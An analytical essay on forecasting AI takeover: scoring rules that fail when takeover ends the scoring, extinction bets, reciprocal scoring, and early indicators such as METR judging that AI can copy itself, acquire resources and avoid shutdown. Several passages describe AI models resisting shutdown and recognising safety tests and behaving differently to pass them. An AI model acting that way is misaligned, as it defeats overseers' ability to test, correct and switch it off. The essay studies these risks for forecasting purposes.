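Scoring forecasters by how far their means were from the actual dates can pick the wrong forecaster, even when the judge has every date. When Taggart and colleagues did this with the full results of their simulation, Penny's means missed by 0.706 months on average and Hannah's by 0.729, so Penny wrongly won again. Hannah won when they scored medians the same way.

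"In what year do you expect AI to surpass human intelligence?" is a poor question because some people will answer with a mean, some with a median and some with the year they think most likely. The most likely year is the worst answer for a judge, because no scoring rule makes it the best answer in general, even after the event has happened. "By what year is there a 50% chance that AI will have surpassed human intelligence?" is just as quick to ask, and a judge can start scoring the answers before the event happens.

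## Scoring when the event could end the scoring

A cut-off in December 2043 is useful only if there is still a judge in December 2043 to apply it. Suppose a takeover would kill the judge or destroy the records. Scores then exist only in worlds without a takeover. A forecaster who believes takeover has probability *p* and reports *q* gets a Brier score of *q*² in those worlds and no score in the others, so she expects

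(1 − *p*) × *q*²

This is smallest at *q* = 0, whatever *p* is. For someone who shares Hinton's 50% estimate, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.125 and a report of 0% has none. The log score fails in the same way, because its expected penalty, −(1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), is also zero at *q* = 0.

If a takeover would leave no one to judge the forecast, only a "no" can be scored. This rewards forecasters for giving takeover too low a probability, whereas scoring only events that happened rewards them for claiming certainty that the events would happen. Voiding a forecast when its condition fails doesn't create either incentive, because it removes both possible results of the takeover forecast.

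The scores for ordinary censoring work only if the cut-off is unrelated to the date of the event, an assumption that Jonkers and colleagues call conditional independent censoring. A takeover that ends the scoring violates this assumption completely, because the event itself causes the cut-off and only outcomes without a takeover are ever scored.

### Takeovers that leave a judge

Many takeovers would leave people and records in place. Let *s* be the chance that, after a takeover, somebody still scores the forecast and the forecaster still cares about the result. She now expects

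*ps*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

and does best by reporting *ps*/(*ps* + 1 − *p*). The log score gives the same answer.

| Chance that scoring survives a takeover | Best report if she believes 50% | Best report if she believes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 47% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% | 5% |
| 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the judge knew *s*, she could divide the score for a takeover by it, and honest forecasting would again be the best strategy. No weight works when *s* is zero, so the problem is worst for forecasts like Irving's, in which everyone dies. If AI systems only kept some voters from an election, courts and forecasting sites would carry on and *s* would be close to 100%. Takeover falls between these cases. *The Extinction Tournament*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions that AI might defeat humans but let them continue to exist in some form. Those people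 might still have the old forecasts, but they would have little reason to award prizes.

Scoring can bias the threshold forecast too. If every takeover came before the panel's yearly test, nobody would record that AI had passed the threshold in those worlds. On Hinton's numbers, 25 of every 100 worlds would go unscored, and AI would have passed the threshold in 25 of the remaining 75. A forecaster who believed AI had a 50% chance of passing the threshold would therefore get the best expected score by reporting 33%. More frequent tests, with the results published immediately, would reduce this bias.

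Forecasters have noticed the incentive. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quoted a Metaculus user who wrote, half-jokingly, that the best strategy on a question about extinction by 2100 is to give the lowest possible probability. Another commenter replied that the expected benefit was minuscule. A third estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus exists in 2100, a 1% chance that the user is alive and a 15% chance that the user would then care, or about one in 10,000 overall. But one of the two who replied also conceded that the incentive might matter over shorter periods. Christiano's forecasts cover one and three years, and most forecasters expect to be around to collect a score after that.

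The incentive to forecast zero hasn't led everyone to do so. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* reports that Metaculus's track-record-weighted forecast of near-extinction caused by AI rose from 1.56% in June 2022 to 3.39% in September 2023. Nobody knows what the forecast would have been with better incentives.

### Paying the pessimist first

No one can score a forecast of extinction after it comes true, but people can still bet on it if the optimist pays the pessimist at the start. If the world doesn't end, the pessimist pays back more than he received. If it does, he has had the money to spend. The economist Bryan Caplan, who dismisses the idea that AI will wipe out humanity, has made two bets of this kind.

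In January 2017, Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger of AI (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface, so the bet is about extinction rather than takeover. Yudkowsky would owe the money even if AI systems seized all power but spared a few thousand people. A hidden takeover also counts as survival, because the terms disregard the possibility that an AI is deceiving everyone. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet with the same deadline and stakes of $250 against $500.

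*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet, made in 2024. A donor called Vasco gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000 plus inflation.

A pessimist who repays double expects to repay 2 × (1 − *p*) for each dollar she receives. Without interest, she breaks even if she thinks extinction has a 50% chance. With a real interest rate of *r* over *T* years, a later repayment is worth less today, and the break-even probability is

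*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^*T* / 2

| Real interest rate | Break-even for the 2017 bet (13 years) | Break-even for the 2024 bet (3.67 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 5.5% | about 0% | 39% |

Caplan's $100 would have doubled by 2030 anyway at a real interest rate of 5.5%, so he described the wager as mainly a bet that real rates would stay below that.

Even this formula overstates how informative the bets are. In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since the end of the world would also cancel a mortgage. If a pessimist can borrow normally, her probability of extinction doesn't affect which debt is the better deal, because extinction would cancel both. On purely financial grounds, she should prefer the bet only if a loan would cost her more than 5.5% a year above inflation over the 13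 years, or about 21% over the 3.67 years.

Colbourn said banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was irregular, but he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%. He took the bet anyway, mostly to show that he was serious. He also thought money for PauseAI would do far more good in 2024 than in 2028. Yudkowsky wrote that his bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief about the date. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he was jokingly trying to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world.

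Trust also affects the price, because an optimist who doubts that the pessimist will pay has to ask for more, even if he is certain that the world will survive. Vasco assumed he could earn 5% a year elsewhere, so he needed at least a 60% chance of full repayment, and he estimated that chance at about 90%. Colbourn considered offering his house as security but heard that such a contract probably couldn't be enforced.

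A sponsor could learn more by letting the forecaster choose from a scale of bets. The forecaster reports a probability of takeover, *q*, receives *q*² − ⅔*q*³ at the start and repays *q*² if there is no takeover by the deadline. If she believes the probability is *p*, her expected gain is *pq*² − ⅔*q*³, which is highest when *q* equals *p*. With these amounts multiplied by $1,000, someone who reported 50% would receive $167 and repay $250 if there were no takeover. In theory, the forecaster does best by reporting what she believes, even if a takeover ends all scoring, but loans, interest and default would distort this scheme just as they distort the simpler bets.

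### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring doesn't need the outcome at all. The version that Karger and colleagues recommend has four steps:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records on questions that have already resolved.
2. The organiser splits them into two independent groups.
3. Each forecaster tries to predict the median forecast of the other group.
4. The organiser compares each forecast with that median and pays the prizes.

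If the other group's median forecast for the chance of takeover by 2043 were 12%, a forecaster who said 15% would have a squared error of 0.0009, and one who said 40% would have a squared error of 0.078. Both would know their scores within days.

The method relies on forecasters expecting the other group to look for the truth. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

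This argument assumes that people who research a question expect each other to reach the same answer. That is plausible for next month's oil price but much less so for AI takeover, where people who have studied the question for years give very different probabilities.

#### The experiments

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the idea on ten questions that would resolve at the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. They also recruited 17 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in an earlier forecasting tournament. One group, called the reciprocal group, had to predict the superforecasters' answers, while the superforecasters competed to predict the real outcomes.

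| Group | People | What won a prize | Median error, best guesses | Median error, all percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | Closeness to the outcome | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The errors are on a standardised scale where lower is better and the control group's average is zero. On best guesses, the reciprocal group did about as well as the Brier group (*p* = 0.40, where *p* is now the usual measure of statistical significance), and both beat the control group. When Karger and colleagues included people's forecasts for the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (*p* = 0.03). The second result is hard to interpret because the measure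 adds up the squared distance of every percentile from the outcome, which penalises people for giving wide ranges even when they are right to be unsure.

The experiment shows that people will work at predicting a good panel's answers. It is weaker evidence for using the method on takeover, because the experiment's panel had a reason to be accurate that didn't depend on anyone else's opinion. In a reciprocal tournament about takeover, neither group would have such a reason.

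Karger and colleagues' second study did use two groups that predicted each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but this agreement didn't keep them from being far too optimistic about total deaths. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the real figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and deaths had reached nearly three times that number before the end of September.

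#### Objections and replies

A forecaster who thinks the other group is biased has a reason to copy the bias. Karger and colleagues reply that copying no longer improves the forecaster's score if the other group has a strong record of accuracy. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 tournament, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, though on average they estimated the difference at only 15%. Karger and colleagues' reply is even weaker for AI takeover, because a good record on elections and oil prices may not carry over to an event that has never happened.

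Private information causes a similar problem. Someone who has seen an unreleased model may ignore it in her forecast if she thinks the other team doesn't know about it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information freely. This works for a fact in an obscure newspaper article, because if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But if a lab keeps the fact secret and each person has a 0.1% chance of finding it, there is a 95% chance that they all miss it.

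Forecasters might also settle for a lazy answer or coordinate their answers with a friend in the other group. Karger and colleagues would require everyone to contribute visibly to team discussions, have outside judges reward good explanations, and keep team membership anonymous. These measures should help against laziness and cheating, but they can't remove bias from the panel that hard-working forecasters are trying to predict.

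#### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used the method in a tournament on threats to humanity that ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says participants could earn bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the prize money was for things other than predicting extinction, so the survivor-only incentive mattered less.

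The participants who were best at predicting others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were in the long run. The less worried forecasters are not necessarily more reliable, because people often assume that others think as they do. In a tournament where most participants give low numbers, that assumption helps those who give low numbers themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* also reports no correlation between beliefs about existential risk and accuracy on short-run questions.

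The choice of panel also determines which forecast scores best. The median superforecaster gave AI about a 0.4% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave it 3%. A participant would score best by answering 0.4% if judged against the superforecasters and 3% if judged against the experts, whatever the true risk was.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call reciprocal scores a "silver standard" and advise using them warily. They suggest asking people for both their own long-run forecast and their prediction of the other team's median. An organiser can then reward the prediction now and keep the forecast for someone to score later, if that is still possible. This seems the best way to use reciprocal scoring for takeover. It can reward people for studying the question, but a good score shouldn't count as evidence that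 their probability is right.

### Truth serum and self-resolving markets

Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, tries to reward honesty without simply rewarding agreement. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then gives a bonus to answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of respondents say that takeover is more likely than not, but respondents typically predicted 15%. That answer earns log(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, while the opposite answer earns log(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. The reasoning is that people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, so they should expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicts.

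*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that uses its last forecast in place of the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. If that chance were 5%, the market would last for 20 forecasts on average. The market then pays most forecasters according to how much closer they came to the final forecast than the person before them. The last few get a flat fee, because this rule wouldn't give forecasters so near the end an incentive to be honest.

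Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if everybody is rational, starts from the same prior beliefs and brings separate evidence. The final forecaster has seen the most evidence, so that person's forecast can reasonably stand in for the truth. They also point out that rewarding people just for matching each other draws out only what everyone already knows, which is a problem for reciprocal scoring too.

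*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of self-resolving markets, which settle on their own prices, and compares them to a bubble with no underlying value. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The prices had been fairly accurate, but the traders had expected real results to settle the market, so this is weak evidence about the accuracy of self-resolving markets.

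Disagreement about takeover makes the assumption of shared prior beliefs especially hard to accept. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters did not substantially change each other's views in four months of discussion. A self-resolving market would reward the sceptics if a sceptic happened to make the last forecast, but it might have rewarded the pessimists if it had closed one forecast earlier.

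### Whether survival is evidence of safety

Suppose people are still alive when the deadline passes. As in the earlier comparison of Hinton with a sceptic, their survival favours, by 1.8 to one, a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance over one who gave it 50%. But nobody could have recorded extinction, so some people doubt that survivors can count their survival as evidence.

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) explores the effect with a simple model of disasters such as asteroid impacts. A catastrophe has probability *P*, and if it happens, humans survive with probability *Q*. Among the worlds that still have people in them, the share that had a catastrophe is

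*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this comes to 9%, so survivors who estimated the risk from their own history would underestimate it by a factor of more than five. This bias is known as the anthropic shadow. The same formula gives a forecaster's best report when a takeover might end the scoring, because in both cases a catastrophe is counted only if someone is left to record it.

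Critics of the anthropic shadow reply that survival is still evidence. If 100 worlds face a 50% risk of extinction and another 100 face a 10% risk, 50 of the first group and 90 of the second will still have people in them afterwards. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of world she lives in should give the safer kind a 64% chance, or odds of 1.8 to one. The philosopher John Leslie gives the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, all of whom miss. He could never have observed being hit, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose.

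The shadow argument is more persuasive when the evidence is only that some observers exist somewhere, because in a universe with enough inhabited planets, somebody will survive even if the risk on each planet is high. The critics have the better argument about dated forecasts. Someone who wrote down a forecast in 2023 already existed before the test began, and she could work out in advance what she should believe if she were still alive in 2043.

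The shadow still matters to anyone who estimates risk by counting past disasters. Every world with people in it has had zero human extinctions, whether its risk was 10% or 50%. Human survival so far should shift a reader's beliefs by 1.8 to one in the example above, but it can't show that the risk is close to zero. Smaller AI disasters leave a fuller record, because people would survive to count the cases if AI systems repeatedly hacked into banks or resisted being shut down.

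## Choosing indicators that can be observed sooner

Proxy indicators of takeover are events, such as bank hacks and resisted shutdowns, that people can observe sooner than takeover itself and that should change its estimated probability. A judge could score them by 2030, when people would still be around to read the result. But an indicator is useful only if the forecaster says in advance how much it would change her estimate, and the laws of probability limit what she can say.

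### How an indicator changes the estimate

Let U be the event that AI passes the threshold by December 2043 and then takes over within ten years. Hinton's two 50% figures give U a 25% chance. Let C be an indicator with a deadline of December 2030: METR or a similar organisation concludes that the most advanced AI systems can copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Since C either happens or doesn't,

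P(U) = P(U given C) × P(C) + P(U given not C) × P(not C)

Suppose a forecaster gives C a 30% chance and would raise her estimate of U to 45% if C happened. The first term is then 0.45 × 0.30, or 13.5%. The remaining 11.5% has to come from the 70% chance that C does not happen, so her estimate of U in that case must be 0.115/0.70, or about 16%.

A forecaster who would raise her estimate if C occurs must therefore lower it if C does not. Here the estimate would rise by 20 points or fall by about 9, but the fall is more likely, so the two changes cancel out on average.

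People can easily break this rule when thinking about AI incidents. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the conditional trees study, Will Aldred mentions the argument that the most dangerous AIs would probably be good at avoiding warning shots. Someone who accepts this might find both an incident and a quiet decade alarming. But she can't raise her estimate in both cases, so if a quiet decade should raise it, an incident should lower it.

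The identity also limits the size of an update. P(U given C) can't exceed P(U) divided by P(C), so a sceptic who gives U a 0.1% chance can't give more than a 10% chance to anything that would raise her estimate to 1%.

### Value of information

The value of information is how much learning the answer to one question is expected to change a forecast on another. The Forecasting Research Institute measures it as the expected improvement in the log score on U. For the forecaster above, the calculation is:

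| What she knows | Her estimate of U | Expected log penalty on U |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about C yet | 25% | 0.562 |
| C happened (30% chance) | 45% | 0.688 |
| C did not happen (70% chance) | 16% | 0.447 |
| Average after learning about C | 25% | 0.519 |

The value of information is 0.562 − 0.519, or 0.043. Learning the answer to U would reduce the penalty to zero, so no question could be worth more than 0.562 to her, and C is worth 7.7% of that maximum. A "yes" to C would leave her less certain about U than she is now, because 45% is closer to even odds, but on average she expects learning the answer to C to lower her penalty.

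An indicator can be worth little because it is unlikely or because it is barely relevant:

| Indicator | Chance | Estimate of U if it happens | Estimate of U if not | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 30% | 45% | 16% | 7.7% |
| Shocking but unlikely | 1% | 90% | 24% | 1.7% |
| Likely but barely relevant | 50% | 26% | 24% | 0.05% |

### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues designed their 75 questions to find indicators with a high value of information. In 24 interviews of about an hour each, they asked people for their probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, and then which events, at least 10% likely by a date such as 2030, would change that probability most. They repeated this for later dates. They promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

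Eight superforecasters, who on average gave extinction a 0.25% chance, spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions and then about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. McCaslin and colleagues compared the results with ratings of popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (*p* = .025).

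That is a low standard, because the platforms don't choose questions for how informative they are about extinction. Two popular platform questions, about AI-made films and language models playing chess, scored 0.00% of the maximum. The interview questions for 2030 averaged only about 1.2%. The best question overall, on mass deaths followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.34% but doesn't resolve until 2050. The best question for 2030, on administrative disempowerment, scored 3.55%.

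Both of those high scores depend mainly on one person. For the disempowerment question, one rater gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That rater's answers gave the question a score of 25% of the maximum. The other seven raters' scores must have averaged about 0.5% of the maximum.

McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 more worried experts, whose extinction forecasts averaged 16.8%. Only four to six of them rated each question. Their best question scored 14.71% of the maximum, but it is about whether the world will still lack an aligned general AI in 2070. For these experts, questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum and those resolving by 2030 averaged 0.63%, so getting an answer soon may mean accepting a much less informative one.

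Several indicators together can be more informative than any one of them. Seven of the superforecasters gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of four leading questions. Their average risk estimate would be 10.7 times as high as before if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. By the time they gave these forecasts, their average estimate had already risen to 0.94%, well before any of the deadlines. Two people had raised their forecasts, one of them from 1% to 4.2%, perhaps because of recent events or because the exercise led them to reconsider.

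### What the two sides expected to learn by 2030

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) looked for indicators that would bring opponents closer together. In April and May 2023, they recruited 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the concerned participants spent a median of 31 hours on the project, and the sceptics spent a median of 80. Participants read background material, argued online and held about 35 moderated video calls in pairs.

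Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible indicators. The participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 indicators and about an hour on each of four questions. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither had changed its forecast much. The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

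This stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration clearly reported changing their beliefs, while 41% said it was complicated.

The near-term question that did most to bring the two sides together was C, the indicator in the example above. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with one pair of participants:

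| | Concerned participant | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that C happens by the end of 2030 | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, current estimate | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe if C happens | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if C does not happen | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

If C happens, the two will disagree more than before. Rosenberg and colleagues still expect the gap to shrink overall, from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by 5.35%, because C probably won't happen, and if it doesn't, the concerned participant will become less worried. That reduction looks slightly too large. It comes from a logarithmic measure of disagreement, while averaging the two possible gaps directly, using the pair's combined 22% chance of C, gives 21.7 points.

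The effect is so small because, under the identity, each participant's own estimate must stay the same on average. If the two agreed on the chance of C, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points, as long as the concerned participant's estimate remained the higher one. The expected gap can shrink only because they disagree about how likely C is. If the sceptic is right that C has a 15% chance, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points.

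Many popular topics were irrelevant to the median participant on both sides, including faster US economic growth, AI-written journal articles and apps, and a US law requiring tests before AI systems are released. The most informative 2030 question for each side was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. These people were superforecasters for the sceptics and five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, for the concerned group. Such questions are easy to resolve, but they measure opinion, and the trusted people would still need other evidence to change their minds.

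### Four kinds of indicator

Capability indicators measure what AI can do. The best known is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results. The November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the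 evaluations useful.

Behaviour in safety tests is closer to what people fear. Testers can set up a situation in which a model could resist shutdown, deceive its operators or copy itself, then record what the model does. C belongs partly here and partly with the capability indicators, because a model might be able to avoid shutdown without being inclined to.

Real incidents are more persuasive than staged ones, but someone has to establish what happened. METR has investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone forecasting the number of such incidents should specify who investigates them and how serious an incident must be to count.

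Institutional responses include laws, treaties and outside audits. In autumn 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This assessment would satisfy an indicator that required only that a leading lab allow an outside assessment, but not one that required the public to be able to check the evidence.

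In 2023, the median concerned participant in Rosenberg and colleagues' project saw an 80% chance that by 2030 a US law would require AI systems to be tested before release. The median sceptic saw a 10% chance. Whether such a law passes by then would therefore tell us a lot about which group understands politics better, although neither median participant thought the law would change the risk of catastrophe.

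### How indicators mislead

A test stops being informative when models can do nearly everything in it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR could no longer measure its time horizon precisely. Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, so the answer to whether the model had passed 20 hours would have depended heavily on noise.

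The usual remedy is to add harder tasks, but this changes the indicator. METR's revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that the revision made estimated progress look much faster, at about tenfold a year compared with threefold before 2024. If the time horizon starts at 25 hours, for example, it would reach 250 hours after a year of tenfold growth and 75 after a year of threefold growth. A threshold of 100 hours would distinguish these forecasts, but only if the question specifies which version of the test counts and what happens if METR replaces it.

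A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that safe models pass a shutdown test 95% of the time and dangerous ones 40%. A pass should raise her confidence that the model is safe from 50% to 70%. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and always pass when they do, their overall pass rate is 70%, and a pass should raise her confidence only to 58%. If they always recognise it, a pass should not raise her confidence at all.

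An indicator becomes less reliable when people have a reason to change it. Developers can train models on tasks that a computer can check, which raises time horizons more than other abilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's results to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, but that conclusion needs evidence about work outside software.

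The same problem affects incidents and laws. If a government promises to halt training after two serious incidents, labs have a reason to classify the second one as minor. A forecaster who uses incident counts as an indicator should then trust a low count less than before the promise.

Vague criteria make the problem worse, and C has them too. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong objected that one of C's requirements was much harder than the others and would take a team of human engineers. One of the project's sceptics worried about the opposite case, in which AI only barely meets the criteria, so a "yes" would mean something different to the sceptic than to the reader.

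### The link that the indicator doesn't test

Scoring a forecast of C tests only P(C), not P(U given C). Suppose two forecasters both give C a 30% chance, but if C happened, one would raise her estimate of takeover to 45% and the other would raise his to 2%. They will get the same score in 2030 whether or not C happens. Even if they also agreed on a hundred other indicators and were right about all of them, their scores wouldn't show which of them was badly wrong about the danger of takeover.

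Participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project would have this problem after a "yes" on C. They would agree that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the median concerned participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the median sceptic at 1%.

Forecasters can even be unsure whether an event should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. The experts in the conditional trees study thought administrative disempowerment would make extinction 1.9 times as likely. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked concerned participants about two AI disasters with rising death tolls, their median estimate of catastrophe was 17% if the disasters happened and 23% if they didn't. Most of them expected such disasters to make society take the danger more seriously, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In an earlier, ten-minute version of the question, the same group's median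 estimate if the disasters happened was 37%. Scoring whether the disasters happen won't show whether 17% or 37% was the better estimate.

Success on indicators may still be some evidence about the link, if the same understanding of AI lies behind both. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally:

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of C | 30% | 5% |
| Takeover, before anyone knows about C | 25% | 1% |
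| Takeover if C happens | 45% | 2% |

The reader starts at 13%, the average of the two forecasters' estimates of takeover. If C happens, the evidence favours the worried forecaster by six to one. If she thinks credibility about C carries over fully to takeover, she should now give the worried forecaster 86% of the weight, which results in a 39% chance of takeover. If she thinks the two skills are unrelated, she should keep weighting both forecasters equally, which results in 23.5%.

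Nobody knows where between those two numbers she should be. Most of the questions in the collaboration resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute says it is still unclear how much accuracy on them should affect trust in forecasts for 2100. It is also unclear how much a record of accurate capability forecasts should affect that trust.

### Committing to updates in advance

Indicators are still worth using, because a forecaster who commits to her updates in advance lets others hold her to her reasoning. If she writes today that she will go to 45% after a "yes" and 16% after a "no", anyone can check in 2031 whether she did, and she can't treat every result as confirmation of what she already believed. Critics can also challenge the 45% before anyone knows the result, by asking why she thinks C is so dangerous.

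McCaslin and colleagues suggest following up with their forecasters as questions resolve from 2030 onward, to see whether the forecasters update as they had expected to. They have also put the extinction question and four indicators on Metaculus, along with conditional questions linking them, so that other people can record their updates.

The AI Futures Project's recent shift to 2027 shows why an earlier record is useful. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, the author who expected superhuman AI researchers soonest, gave them only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic prompted the shift, but Lifland and colleagues note that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times the historical pace. With that record, readers can see how far the authors moved and judge whether such an uncertain estimate, based largely on evidence the public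 can't inspect, justified the change.

Sticking to a promised update isn't always right. Other things will happen before 2030, and a forecaster who ignored them to keep her promise would be less accurate. She should be free to depart from the planned number, provided she explains what else changed. A commitment for the example above could look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | AI passes the threshold by December 2043 and takes over within ten years |
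| Estimate today | 25%, on 5 December 2026 |
| Indicator | By December 2030, METR concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, under criteria saved with this forecast |
| Replacement judge | A named organisation, if METR no longer does such tests |
| Chance of a "yes" | 30% |
| Estimate after a "yes" | 45% |
| Estimate after a "no" | 16% |
| If the judge annuls the question | No change because of this indicator |
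| Reason for the link | Human operators could no longer rely on switching a dangerous system off |
| Other news that could change the estimate | A verified international halt to large training runs, or a reliable method for controlling such systems |
| Review | In January 2031, publish the new estimate and explain any difference of more than five points from the planned one |

She shouldn't wait until the deadline to update her estimate. If the chance of C has fallen to 15% by 2029 and nothing else has changed, her estimate of takeover should already be about 21%. A second indicator would need its own "yes" and "no" rows, plus an estimate for each of the four combined results. If two indicators would each raise her estimate from 25% to 45%, multiplying the increases would take it to 81%, which is far too high if both indicators reflect the same underlying ability.

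## How earlier AI timeline forecasts turned out

A forecaster who starts a log like this today will have few results to check before 2030. But people have been forecasting AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed.

### Predictions with deadlines

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. This forecast was easy to check in 1985 because it had a deadline and covered all work, so a single job that machines couldn't do was enough to refute it.

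Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted, in 1958, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. This was easy to judge too, because chess has an official champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, so their prediction came true almost 30 years late.

Hinton also made a prediction that did not come true by its first deadline. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The deadline and the named profession make the prediction fairly easy to check. By 2021, AI had matched radiologists in some studies of reading mammograms, but hospitals still needed radiologists for the rest of the job. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

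A judge can't tell how much probability Hinton's "five years, maybe ten" gives to each date, and "5 to 20 years" has the same problem. If "completely obvious" meant a 95% chance by 2021, his missed forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, far worse than the 0.25 that any 50% forecast gets.

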